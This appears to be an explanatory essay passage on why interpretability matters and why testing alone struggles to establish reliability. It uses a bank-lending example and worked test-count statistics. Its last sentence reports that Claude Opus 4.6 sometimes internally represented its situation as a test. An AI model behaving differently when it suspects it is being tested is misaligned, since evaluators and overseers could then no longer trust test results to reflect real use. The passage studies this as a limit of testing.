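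The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that they should pursue that goal directly because there may be other ways to achieve it. For example, a bank could look for discrimination by comparing its model's decisions and mistakes across groups, without examining how the model works. But this comparison would not show what determined a particular refusal, which the applicant would need to know to challenge it.

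Reliability is harder to establish by testing for a general system, because people can use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Even for a fixed task, 3,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. Drug trials can rely on the second assumption because a drug acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. The assumption is less safe for Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes internally represented its situation as a test.
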